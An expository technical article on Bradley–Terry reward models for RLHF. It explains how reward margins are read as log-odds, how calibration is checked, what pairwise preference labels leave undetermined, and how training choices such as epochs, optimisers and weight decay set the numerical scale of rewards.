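# The Scale of Bradley–Terry Rewards and the Meaning of Reward Margins

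## How a Bradley–Terry reward model is trained and read

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. Developers of language models use one when no written rule captures the qualities they want, such as helpfulness or tone. People compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to give a higher reward to the response they chose. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

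Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry model as the most common kind of reward model. It is named after a statistical model of paired comparisons, and that model limits what the rewards can mean. A single reward means very little, but the gap between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt means more. People use this gap in several ways, and the justification is not the same for all of them.

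### From comparisons to a loss

A Bradley–Terry reward model is trained on a preference dataset. Each entry holds a prompt x, two responses, and a label for the response that an annotator (a person or another language model) chose. Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue. Response a explains the scattering of light in three sentences, and response b takes a rambling page to explain the same thing. If the annotator picks a, the entry records that a won. Some datasets also rate how clearly it won, but the standard loss ignores these ratings.

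Turning these entries into a training signal takes an assumption about how choices come about. The Bradley–Terry model gives every response a positive strength, and sets the probability that a beats b equal to a's share of the two strengths added together. If each strength is e raised to the power of a reward r, the share simplifies to

P(a beats b, given x) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

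The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals 1/2 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive inputs. The difference inside it is the margin Δ. Solving for Δ gives Δ = log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the probability p, so a Bradley–Terry margin is measured in units of log-odds.

Training looks for the network weights that make the observed labels as probable as possible. For one entry, with Δ now standing for the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, this means lowering the loss

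−log σ(Δ),

averaged over the dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. In practice, developers take a language model and attach a small linear layer that converts its internal state at the last token into a single number. They run both responses through this network, subtract, and adjust the weights. The slope of the loss is −(1 − σ(Δ)), so a pair in the wrong order has a strong effect on the weights and a pair with a comfortable margin has a weak one, though at no finite margin does the effect vanish. Most developers make only one pass over the data, Lambert notes, to avoid overfitting.

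If response a has a reward of 2.1 and response b has 0.9, the margin is 1.2. Since σ(1.2) is 0.77, the predicted preference for a is 77%, or odds of about 3.3 to 1. The loss on this entry is 0.26 if the annotator picked a and 1.46 if the annotator picked b. Adding the same constant (an offset) to both rewards changes neither the prediction nor the loss. Adding 100, for example, gives 102.1 and 100.9, but the margin is still 1.2, so the labels provide no basis for calling 102.1 a high reward. Multiplying both rewards by a positive number changes their scale, which keeps the order of the responses but changes the prediction. Doubling the original rewards gives 4.2 and 1.8, with a margin of 2.4 and a predicted preference of 92%.

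Margins also add. If response a beats b by 1.2 and b beats c by 0.5, the model implies that a beats c by 1.7, a predicted preference of 85%, even if no one has compared a with c. This additivity is a substantive assumption about people's preferences. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to a 1955 argument by I. J. Good, who showed that requiring odds to multiply along such chains is enough to derive the model.

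Rizvi and Singh (2026), in *Bayesian Bradley-Terry Framework for Ranking Multi-Indicator Entities*, credit the formula to a 1929 paper by mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Hamilton and his co-authors date it to 1928 and add that Zermelo was writing about chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. It reached deep reinforcement learning when Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- or two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and fitted a reward function to their choices. Christiano and colleagues compared their rewards to Elo points, the chess ratings used to estimate who will win from the difference between two players' scores.

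*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) was an influential application to language models. Labellers compared summaries of Reddit posts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the log-odds that a labeller would judge a summary the better one. They then shifted the model's outputs so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, since the additive constant is arbitrary. They used the shifted output directly as the reward for reinforcement learning, so the language model was trained to maximise the same quantity that predicted labellers' choices.

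### Accuracy and calibration

The usual score for a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons held back from training:

accuracy = (number of test pairs with Δ > 0) / (number of test pairs).

Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, so a margin of 0.01 in the right direction counts as much as a margin of 10. Any transformation that preserves the order of the rewards, such as adding a constant or doubling them, leaves accuracy unchanged. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that correct order is enough, because a reward model's purpose is to identify good responses. They are right when the task is to pick the best of sixteen candidate answers to one prompt, but using the size of a margin requires more than the correct order.

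Checking the sizes of reward margins requires a test of calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among all the pairs with a predicted preference of 77%, annotators should choose the favoured response 77% of the time. As Sun and colleagues point out, preference datasets typically compare a given response with one other response, once. With only one comparison per pair, the test has to group different pairs with similar predictions to measure a frequency.

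The common summary of that check is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the n test pairs into bins B₁, …, B_M by confidence, meaning the probability σ(|Δ|) that the model gives to whichever response it scores higher. Then

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where conf(Bₘ) is the average confidence in a bin and acc(Bₘ) is the share of its pairs on which the annotator agreed. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for measuring uncertainty in reward models, reaches the same quantity by another route: it enters every pair twice, the second time with the responses swapped and the label reversed. The precaution matters because datasets list the chosen response first. Without the swapped copies the observed frequency of "first response wins" would be 100% in every bin, and a perfectly calibrated model would look badly under-confident.

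An invented test set of 1,000 pairs illustrates how the ECE can change while accuracy stays the same. On 600 pairs, the margin has size 1.2, which gives a confidence of 77%, and the model orders 75% of them correctly. On the other 400, the margin has size 2.4, which gives a confidence of 92%, and the model orders 80% correctly. Overall accuracy is 77%, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.06. Doubling every reward leaves the order of every pair unchanged, so accuracy stays at 77%, but the confidences rise to 92% and 99% and the ECE rises to 0.18.

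*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a check of this kind on Anthropic's reward models for an early assistant. It plots accuracy against the size of the margin, next to the curve 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) that perfect calibration would produce. A model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness followed the curve closely. One trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident, meaning that annotators agreed with its ordering a little more often than its margins implied. Calibration got worse at high scores, which is where reinforcement learning pushes a language model.

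### Three readings of a margin

The loss most directly supports reading a margin as a predicted probability of choice. On this reading, a margin of 1.2 means that about 77 annotators in 100 would pick a. Sun and colleagues describe one version, in which each annotator has a fixed bias for or against each response and the 77% comes from drawing an annotator at random. The randomness could equally come from a single annotator whose choices vary. Either way, the 77% is a prediction about choices that further labels could show to be false.

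Reading reward margins as probabilities helps when deciding which preference labels to trust. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran an independent reward model over five public preference datasets. In four of them, the chosen response got the higher reward in only 70–80% of pairs. That figure depends only on the sign of each margin, but what to do about the remaining pairs depends on the margin's size. If the chosen response trails by 0.1, the model's probability that it is preferred is 48%, and the label is unremarkable. If it trails by 4, the probability is less than 2%, and a mistaken label is a serious possibility.

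The error may also be in the reward model. The Anthropic team found a test pair on how US presidential elections work, in which one answer admitted ignorance and the other was fluent, detailed and subtly inaccurate. Their reward models scored the inaccurate answer far higher. The team suspected that this was partly because people had written both answers, while the training data contained only model-written ones. A script that removed labels contradicted by large margins would have removed the correct label for this pair.

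Reading the margin as strength of preference, or how much better a is than b, is only partly right. People overlook small differences and notice large ones, so when choice probabilities are not near 0 or 1, a more reliable choice often goes with a bigger improvement. The connection fails where everyone agrees. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare removing an obvious spelling error with replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Annotators would choose the improved response nearly 100% of the time in both cases, and a Bradley–Terry fit to those choices would give the two improvements equally large margins.

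The strength of a preference matters when a developer has to weigh a risky answer against a safe one, because reinforcement learning maximises average reward, which depends on the size of each reward. Suppose a cautious answer to a question about drug doses has a reward of 1.0. A bolder style of answering produces a more helpful response, with a reward of 2.0, nine times in ten, and a dangerous response, with a reward of −3.0, the tenth time. The bold style averages 1.5, so training favours it. If the dangerous response had scored −10, the average would be 0.8 and training would favour the cautious answer. The order of the three responses is the same in both cases, and the predicted preference for the cautious answer over the dangerous one rises only from 98.2% to 99.998%.

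With one label per pair, no one could tell those two probabilities apart. Human error brings them even closer together. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however large the gap in reward, and under that assumption the observable probabilities would be 93% and 95%. The decision between boldness and caution therefore depends on a part of the scale that people's choices provide very little information about. Anthropic's researchers still used the raw score as their reward. They wrote that there was "no good reason" to do so beyond precedent and simplicity, and suggested that penalising bad behaviour more heavily might improve the worst outputs.

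Comparing margins between prompts assumes that a margin of 1.2 means the same thing on one prompt as on another. Good overall calibration does not establish this, even when margins are read only as probabilities. For example, a bin with 77% confidence and 77% accuracy may consist half of arithmetic questions, on which the model is right 90% of the time, and half of requests for poems, on which it is right 64% of the time. The assumption is even less reliable when margins are read as amounts of quality, because a modest improvement can produce a large margin where annotators share a standard, and a considerable improvement can produce a small margin where their tastes differ.

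People who filter datasets often rely on this comparison. *COIG-P* (2025) built a Chinese preference dataset by having language models score the responses to each query and discarding every pair whose scores differed by less than 2.0. The scores came directly from the language models rather than from a Bradley–Terry model, but a single cut-off on Bradley–Terry margins follows the same logic. The threshold was chosen by experiment. A model trained on the filtered pairs generally did better on a benchmark as the threshold rose to 2.0, and worse beyond that. Djuhera and colleagues pooled reward-model margins across all the prompts in a dataset to judge how cleanly it separates good responses from bad. They also used rewards to select pairs for a new mixture, and found that they needed other signals as well, such as the quality of the prompt. A threshold can evidently be useful on average, but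 it may still discard most of the pairs about poetry and keep most of the pairs about arithmetic, for reasons that have little to do with which pairs are worth learning from.

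## What pairwise choices determine and what they leave free

Applying a single cut-off to reward margins assumes that the comparisons used to train the reward model determine the size of those margins. Some doubts about this assumption come from having too few labels, but others would remain however many times annotators compared every pair of responses to every prompt. Statisticians call a quantity identified when the probability distribution of the data allows it only one value.

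### A free offset for each prompt

Let C be any function of the prompt, and add it to every reward, so that r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x,a) − r′(x,b) = [r(x,a) + C(x)] − [r(x,b) + C(x)] = r(x,a) − r(x,b).

Adding a constant C to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the margins between those answers unchanged. The predicted probabilities therefore stay the same, and so does their product, the likelihood of the dataset. C can take a different value on every prompt. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every answer to questions about the sky and subtracting 40 from the reward of every answer to questions about drug doses would leave each label exactly as probable as before.

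As long as the logistic formula holds, the labels leave no other freedom. Suppose r and r′ predict the same probability for every pair. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so equal probabilities require equal margins, and rearranging r′(x,a) − r′(x,b) = r(x,a) − r(x,b) gives

r′(x,a) − r(x,a) = r′(x,b) − r(x,b).

The two reward functions therefore differ by the same amount at a and b, and at every response that a chain of comparisons connects to them. If annotators compare a with b and c with d, but no chain of comparisons links the two pairs, each pair has its own offset. Only the network's tendency to score similar texts similarly then constrains the difference between the two offsets.

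*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that scores like these give a developer no trustworthy minimum score for an acceptable answer. It addresses this by collecting extra labels that rate individual responses as good, normal or bad.

### Utility, noise and their ratio

To see what the labels say about scale, one needs an account of why choices vary at all. The standard one in economics is the random-utility model. A person attaches a utility to each option, evaluates it with some random error, and picks whichever comes out higher on that occasion. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the perceived value of response a is

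U(a) = u(a) + s·ε(a),

where u(a) is the utility, ε(a) is a random draw from a fixed distribution, and s is the noise scale. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, apply this account to reward models. They set s to 1 and draw ε independently for each response from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below t is exp(−e^(−t)).

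The annotator picks a when U(a) > U(b), which happens when ε(b) < ε(a) + δ, with δ = (u(a) − u(b))/s. If ε(a) equals t, the probability of this is exp(−e^(−(t+δ))). Averaging over t, whose density is e^(−t)·exp(−e^(−t)), gives

P(a beats b) = ∫ e^(−t) · exp(−e^(−t)(1 + e^(−δ))) dt.

Substituting w = e^(−t) turns this into the integral of exp(−w(1 + e^(−δ))) from zero to infinity, which is 1/(1 + e^(−δ)). So

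P(a beats b) = σ((u(a) − u(b))/s).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, and the margin Δ is a difference in utility divided by the noise scale. Multiplying every utility u and the noise scale s by the same positive number c leaves Δ and every choice probability unchanged, so choices determine the ratio u/s but not u or s separately.

Suppose response a scores 6 points higher than response b on an ideal measure of helpfulness, and annotators' judgements have a noise scale of 5 points. The margin is 6/5 = 1.2, and annotators choose response a in 77% of comparisons. A difference of 0.6 points with a noise scale of 0.5 would produce the same 77%. If more careful annotators halve the noise scale from 5 points to 2.5, the margin doubles to 2.4 and the share rises to 92%, although neither response has improved.

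Train writes in *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, a standard textbook, that utility "has no natural level or scale". EPFL's lecture course on the same models, *Multinomial logit*, sets the scale parameter to 1 because choice data cannot identify it, and warns students that a parameter they cannot identify may still exist. Annotators do vary in how consistent they are, but their choices do not show how much of a margin is due to consistency and how much to quality.

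### Why the scale of log-odds is different

Whether the scale of a Bradley–Terry reward is arbitrary, as people often say, depends on whether they mean the scale of u or of r.

*The BCHOICE Procedure*, a manual page for the statistical package SAS, shows how U and r get confused. It states that multiplying the utilities by a constant leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. This is true of U, which includes the noise, but not of r, because the Bradley–Terry formula fixes the scale of the noise at 1. Doubling r alone moves a prediction of 77% to 92%. SAS gives the variance of Gumbel noise as π²/6, so a margin of 1 is a utility difference of about 0.78 standard deviations of the noise in a single evaluation.

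Once the size of the noise is fixed, the labels determine the scale. If annotators choose a over b in 77% of an unlimited number of trials, the margin must be log(0.77/0.23) = 1.21. Fang and colleagues state that, for reward models with a fixed noise distribution, the choices identify r up to an additive constant. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2021) restates a theorem by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce that covers choices among any number of options. The theorem assumes that every option has a non-zero probability and that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. The probabilities then determine a score for each option, again up to one additive constant.

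The condition about non-zero probabilities excludes deterministic preferences. If everyone always prefers a, the log-odds are infinite, so no finite margin fits exactly and a larger one always fits better. A finite dataset can produce the same situation by chance. When preferences are nearly unanimous, small errors in the estimated probability change the margin a lot. At a preference probability of 77%, an error of one percentage point moves the margin by about 0.06. At 99%, the margin is 4.60, but it falls to 3.89 if the estimate is one point too low and becomes infinite if it is one point too high. Sun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their bound on the error in an estimated margin, which has p(1 − p) in the denominator, and they advise comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

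For a single pair with n labels, the standard error of the log-odds is roughly 1/√(np(1 − p)). A hundred labels at 77% give a standard error of 0.24, so the margin is 1.2, give or take about 0.5 (two standard errors). With only one label per pair, a reward model has to get its scale by pooling pairs. It assigns similar margins to many pairs, and the share of those pairs on which annotators agree with its ordering determines how large the margins should be. The accuracy of the margins is therefore limited by how well the network identifies which pairs are alike.

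Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons and some regularity conditions, a neural Bradley–Terry model converges to the "real reward value" up to an additive constant. Their derivation assumes that the difference between an annotator's biases towards two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, which sets the noise scale to 1. If the noise scale is instead s, the model converges to u/s, up to an additive constant.

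### Annotator skill and the spread of quality

A worked example from the same paper shows that the two parts of the ratio merge completely. An annotator orders a pair correctly with probability σ(β·|u(a) − u(b)|), where β is the annotator's skill and equals 1/s in the notation above. At β = 0 the annotator chooses at random, and as β grows the error rate approaches zero. The utilities of the responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution with variance σₓ², so σₓ measures how much the responses differ in quality.

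The share of correct labels then depends only on the product β²σₓ². For products of 1, 2, 4 and 10, Sun and colleagues report shares of about 67%, 73%, 78% and 84%. These figures hold if σₓ² is the variance of the gap between two responses. If it is the variance of single responses, as the paper defines it, the shares are about 73%, 78%, 83% and 88%. An annotator with β = 2 judging responses with σₓ = 1 produces the same share of correct labels as an annotator with β = 1 judging responses with σₓ = 2. The distribution of choice probabilities is also the same, so a more detailed analysis of the labels would not help distinguish the two cases.

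Suppose a developer hires better annotators and, at the same time, switches to a model that writes more varied responses. Agreement rises and the reward margins widen. The developer cannot tell from the labels alone which change was responsible, but could find out by having both groups of annotators judge the same responses.

### Conventions that set the unit

Researchers who want separate numbers for utility and noise have to add something that the choices do not supply. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, add a rule about totals. They personalise a model by blending several versions of it, each trained to do well on one reward, and they infer from a user's pairwise choices how much weight to give each version. In their model, the log-odds of choosing output A over output B are

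(w₁d₁ + … + w_L d_L)/τ,

where dᵢ is the (normalised) difference between the outputs on reward i, wᵢ is the user's weight on that reward, and τ plays the part of the noise scale. Multiplying all the weights and τ by the same number changes nothing. Shen and colleagues therefore require the weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1, which is called a simplex constraint.

Suppose the choices between two rewards imply that w₁/τ = 1.5 and w₂/τ = 0.5. Under the simplex constraint, the weights sum to 1, so τ is 0.5 and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the squares of the weights had to sum to 1 instead, τ would be 0.63 and the weights 0.95 and 0.32. Both versions predict every choice identically. The choices show that the user cares three times as much about the first reward as about the second, given how the rewards are standardised. The value of τ depends on the rule for the weights' total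 and has no meaning apart from that rule.

Even the ratio of the weights can be determined only if the comparisons are varied enough. If the two options in each pair differed by the same amount on both rewards, the user's choices would determine only the sum of the weights divided by τ. Shen and colleagues give the general condition, which is that the observed reward differences must span the space of rewards.

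Fang and colleagues add information instead of a rule. Their model gives each response its own average reward and its own noise, so both can again be multiplied by a common factor without changing the predicted choices. To remove this freedom, they label each response by whether its quality exceeds a lower threshold and whether it exceeds a higher one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response exceeds the first with probability 84% and the second with probability 50%. If the noise is normally distributed, the response's average reward and standard deviation must both be 1. The labels show where a response stands against a fixed standard, which comparisons alone cannot do. The unit is still a choice, because if the upper threshold were 10 instead of 1, the average and standard deviation would both be 10. In their experiments, the labels came from the scores of another reward model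 or a language-model judge, so the meaning of the thresholds depends on what those scores measure.

### The logistic curve is an assumption

Everything so far assumes Gumbel noise. If the noise in the difference between two evaluations is normally distributed instead, the cumulative normal curve replaces the logistic function, which gives the Thurstone model of 1927. The same choice frequencies then imply different gaps. With the normal noise scaled to a variance of 1, a 77% preference implies a gap of 0.74, compared with 1.21 in the logistic model, and a 99.9% preference implies a gap of 3.09, compared with 6.91. A change of units cannot reconcile the two models, because the gap for a 99.9% preference is 5.7 times the gap for a 77% preference in the logistic model but 4.2 times in the normal model.

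Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proves that rich enough comparisons determine the rewards up to one positive factor and an offset for each prompt, whatever the curve, provided the same curve applies to every pair. For any single pair, a different increasing curve can fit the labels equally well if the reward gap changes to match. But gaps, like margins, have to add along a chain of comparisons. When the comparisons are rich enough, the only increasing transformation that keeps all the gaps additive is multiplication by a positive constant. *Sign-SZPO* (2025), which presents a reinforcement-learning method for an unknown curve, instead holds that recovering the true reward without knowing the curve is "difficult, if not impossible", and so uses only the direction of preferences.

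In practice, there is little evidence for one curve over another. Suppose 77% of annotators prefer a to b and 77% prefer b to c. The logistic model predicts that 91.8% will prefer a to c, and the normal model predicts 93.0%. Even if the first two figures were known exactly, it would take about 2,000 labels on the third pair to tell these predictions apart. The models' predictions differ most for very large reward gaps, where frequencies are hardest to measure.

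Whitfill and Slocum tested the logistic assumption by asking five labellers how much they would pay to get one response rather than the other, on more than 25,000 pairs. The amounts were more concentrated around the centre and had thinner tails than a logistic distribution. This is only weak evidence against the assumption, because the Bradley–Terry model assumes logistic noise around the gap for each pair, and the pooled amounts mix that noise with real differences between pairs.

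### Does choice frequency measure intensity?

Even with the right curve, a gap in u/s might not correspond to how strongly someone prefers one option to the other. Economists and psychologists have argued for decades about whether it does. The best evidence for a connection comes from perception. People pick the brighter of two lights more reliably when the difference in brightness is larger, and experiments have found the same pattern for favourite colours and gambles.

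Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues build on this with a "psychometric utility", a single function whose values rank the options, whose differences rank the intensities of preference, and whose absolute differences rank how easy the comparisons are. In their example, a person chooses among four QR codes and receives one euro for every black square in the chosen code. With no time to look, the person's choices give no information about their preferences. With unlimited time, the person counts the squares and always takes the code with 248, so the choices show only the order. With a few seconds, the person can sample only some of the squares and will confuse 242 with 248 more often than 229 with 248, so the error rates carry information about the size of the differences.

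*ResponseRank* (2025) takes a similar view of reward models. It argues in an appendix that differences in Bradley–Terry utility meaningfully represent preference strength, because larger differences push choice probabilities closer to 0 or 1. The obvious objection is Whitfill and Slocum's contrast between a spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, which fits the QR-code story quite well. Both faults are easy to spot, so the annotators resemble the person with unlimited time.

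The QR code example also shows a limit that applies even when choice probabilities are not extreme. If the payment rises to 1,000 euros a square and the person still samples the same few squares, every difference in value becomes a thousand times larger, but the error rates stay the same. Error rates measure how easily the person can tell the options apart, which corresponds to differences in value only within one kind of task at one level of stakes.

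Whitfill and Slocum also trained one model on the stated payments and another on ordinary choices, then used the differences in each model's implied rewards to predict payments on held-out pairs. The model trained on payments had 56% lower squared error, which supports their view that choices miss much of the intensity of preferences. But squared error depends on units, and training on choices does not tie rewards to the scale of money, so some of the gap may come from scale alone.

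Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, point out that without any assumption about the noise, choices reveal nothing about preferences, not even which option has the higher average utility. Suppose four annotators in five prefer a response with a joke to the plain version by 1 unit, and the fifth, who finds the joke offensive, prefers the plain version by 9 units. The response with the joke wins 80% of the comparisons, but its average utility is 1 unit lower. A Bradley–Terry model rules this case out by assuming that the noise in the utility difference is symmetric.

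Their solution is to record how long each choice takes, since people decide faster when the difference in utility is larger. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that x has at least as high a utility as y if, at every point in time, at least as many people have chosen x as have chosen y. The joke fails this test because the offended annotators would answer first, so an analyst who used the test would not draw the wrong conclusion. If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank pairs by the size of their utility difference. For an option that wins with probability p, the measure is the (1 − p)/p quantile of response times among its wins, which is the 25th percentile when p is 80%. A shorter time means a larger difference.

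This is harder to apply to language models than to colours or gambles. Annotators spend much of their time on each pair reading, and reading time depends on length. The theorems still hold when response times include independent random disturbances, but the effect of length is unlikely to be independent, because length often affects which response people prefer.

### Which uses of a reward survive

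Some uses of a reward function do not require resolving everything that pairwise choices leave free. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) gives a general test for whether the remaining ambiguity matters. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every change to the reward function that the data could not detect leaves the result the same.

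Choosing the best of n responses to one prompt requires only their order, but weighing uncertain outcomes, as with the bold and cautious answers about drug doses, also requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) constructs a small decision problem with random outcomes in which a reward function fits a complete set of noiseless preferences perfectly but still leads to the wrong policy, because such preferences fix only the order of the outcomes.

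Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the most common penalty, the ideal trained model gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r(x,y)/λ), where r(x,y) is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. Adding the same offset to every reward for a prompt multiplies all of these terms by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. Doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving λ, so the trained model moves further from its starting point. Kallus notes that this dependence on scale disappears if the developer fixes the amount of drift and lets λ adjust.

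In the table, "yes" means that the change does not affect the result. The change in the last column is to apply the same increasing function, such as r → e^r, to the rewards on all prompts.

| Use of the reward | Different offset for each prompt | One positive factor for all rewards | Any increasing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of n responses to one prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pairwise accuracy within prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
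| Predicted probability of a choice | Yes | No | No |
| Higher expected reward among uncertain options for one prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed penalty strength | Yes | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed total drift | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ranking responses to different prompts by reward | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ranking pairs from different prompts by margin | Yes | Yes | No |
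| Keeping pairs whose margin exceeds a set number | Yes | No | No |

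## How data and training set the numerical scale

Annotators' choices determine the size of a margin once a pair has many labels. But preference datasets usually grow by adding new prompts with new pairs of responses, so most pairs have only one label however large the dataset becomes.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first response with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The true margin is 1 for both pairs. The 1,000 labels are enough to estimate the first pair's margin to within about 0.14 (two standard errors). With only one label, the second pair's best-fitting margin is plus infinity if the first response wins, which happens 73% of the time, and minus infinity if it loses. Most pairs in a preference dataset also have very few labels.

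### Separable data

Suppose a network orders every pair in the training data correctly, so that every margin is positive (statisticians call such data separable). Multiplying all the rewards by a number c greater than 1 changes each margin from Δ to cΔ and reduces the loss on each pair, log(1 + e^(−cΔ)). A larger scale therefore always fits better, and the loss approaches zero without reaching it. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes the problem to the hard label, which sets a target probability of 1 for every pair.

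Large networks come close to this situation because they can tell almost any two texts apart, and so can learn the label of each pair separately. A few training errors are enough to make the optimal scale finite, but that scale reflects the network's accuracy on its training pairs, and is too large for new pairs if the network orders those less accurately. Suppose all margins have the same size. If the network orders 99% of its training pairs correctly, the training loss is lowest at a margin of log(99) ≈ 4.6. If annotators agree with the network on only 77% of new pairs, the appropriate margin for those pairs is about 1.2.

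### One pair, one label

The simplest case is a single pair with a single label, where training adjusts the margin directly. The slope of the loss is −(1 − σ(Δ)), so gradient descent with very small steps obeys

dΔ/dt = 1 − σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^Δ),

where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^Δ and integrating from a margin of zero gives

Δ + e^Δ = t + 1.

| Training time t | Margin Δ | Predicted preference | Loss |
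|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 90% | 0.11 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 99% | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 99.9% | 0.0010 |

In every row, the evidence is a single preference label from one annotator. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes a uniform prior, gives a preference probability of two-thirds after one label, which is a margin of 0.69. During training, the margin passes that value at t = 1.7 and keeps growing. Later on, each tenfold increase in training time adds about 2.3 to the margin, and doubling the learning rate adds about 0.7.

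Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that the same logarithmic growth occurs with many examples. Their theorem covers linear models, and it applies to a reward model if the network's internal representations stay fixed and only the final linear layer learns. Each training example is then the difference between the representations of the chosen and rejected responses. With a small enough learning rate, the weights after t steps are

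w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training pair a margin of at least 1, and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. A pair to which ŵ gives a margin of exactly 1 ends up with a margin of about log t, and a pair to which it gives 2 ends up with about 2 log t. The ratios between margins therefore settle down, although the margins themselves never do. The ratios settle slowly, with an error that shrinks like 1/log t, whereas the training loss falls like 1/t.

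As the weights grow, the model's predictions become more confident, including the wrong ones, which can raise the loss on held-out data. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data). Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the length of the last layer's weight vector rose from 13.6 to 27.5 and the validation loss from 0.52 to 1.18, while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They advise developers to watch the error rate and not to stop training just because the validation loss is rising.

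Their advice suits a classifier whose users need only its decisions, but the rise in loss matters to anyone who reads margins as probabilities. Suppose a reward model orders 77% of held-out pairs correctly and gives all of them margins of the same size. Its average loss is 0.54 if the margins are 1.2 and 1.07 if they are 4.6. The second loss is worse than the 0.69 it would get by predicting 50% for every pair.

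The choice of optimiser also affects how fast margins grow. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, extend the result about direction to linear networks of any depth. They also show that, for linear models with a closely related loss, the direction settles much sooner if larger steps compensate for the vanishing gradient. Adam, a very common optimiser for language models, makes a similar adjustment by dividing each step by a running average of the gradient's recent size. In the one-pair case, Adam would increase the margin roughly in proportion to the number of steps, rather than its logarithm, as long as the gradient shrinks slowly compared with that average. In a small example, Soudry and colleagues found that Adam settled on a different direction from gradient descent, so the choice of optimiser can also change the ratios between margins.

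### What stops the growth

Developers usually stop training long before any of these limits. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that one epoch was best for its reward model and that further epochs quickly raised the validation loss. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports "drastically higher validation loss" from more than one epoch. A single pass helps because each label is new to the network, so the average gradient is that of the loss on unseen data. That loss rises if margins grow larger than annotators' agreement supports. On a second pass, the network has already learned from the labels, and larger margins on the same pairs lower the training loss.

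There is no standard amount of training. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) used two epochs when training only a small set of added weights (LoRA), but one epoch when training the whole network, which overfits more easily. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tried one, two and three epochs and learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.00002. Late in the one-pair calculation, that twentyfold range in learning rate alone would change the margin by about 3. Such differences may not show up in accuracy. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of why RLHF makes responses longer, trained reward models for five epochs and found no significant drop in accuracy on held-out pairs.

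Weight decay, which penalises large weights, creates a finite optimum even on separable data. In the one-pair case, adding a penalty of (κ/2)Δ² to the loss makes training converge to the margin Δ that satisfies 1 − σ(Δ) = κΔ. This margin is 1.6 for κ = 0.1, 3.4 for κ = 0.01 and 5.2 for κ = 0.001. The annotators' preference is the same in all three cases, so the developer's choice of κ determines the margin.

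When annotators disagree about a pair, the margin reflects how their labels split. If three of four annotators prefer response a, the margin settles at log(3) ≈ 1.1. Conflicting labels across similar pairs have the same effect only if the network cannot distinguish the pairs, and a larger network can distinguish more of them.

Soft labels replace the target of 1 with a smaller number. Label smoothing gives every pair the same target. With a target of 0.9, the optimal margin for each pair is log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2, regardless of how strongly annotators would agree about it. Zhu and colleagues instead update the labels after each epoch using the model's own predictions, so that pairs with few comparisons have less influence.

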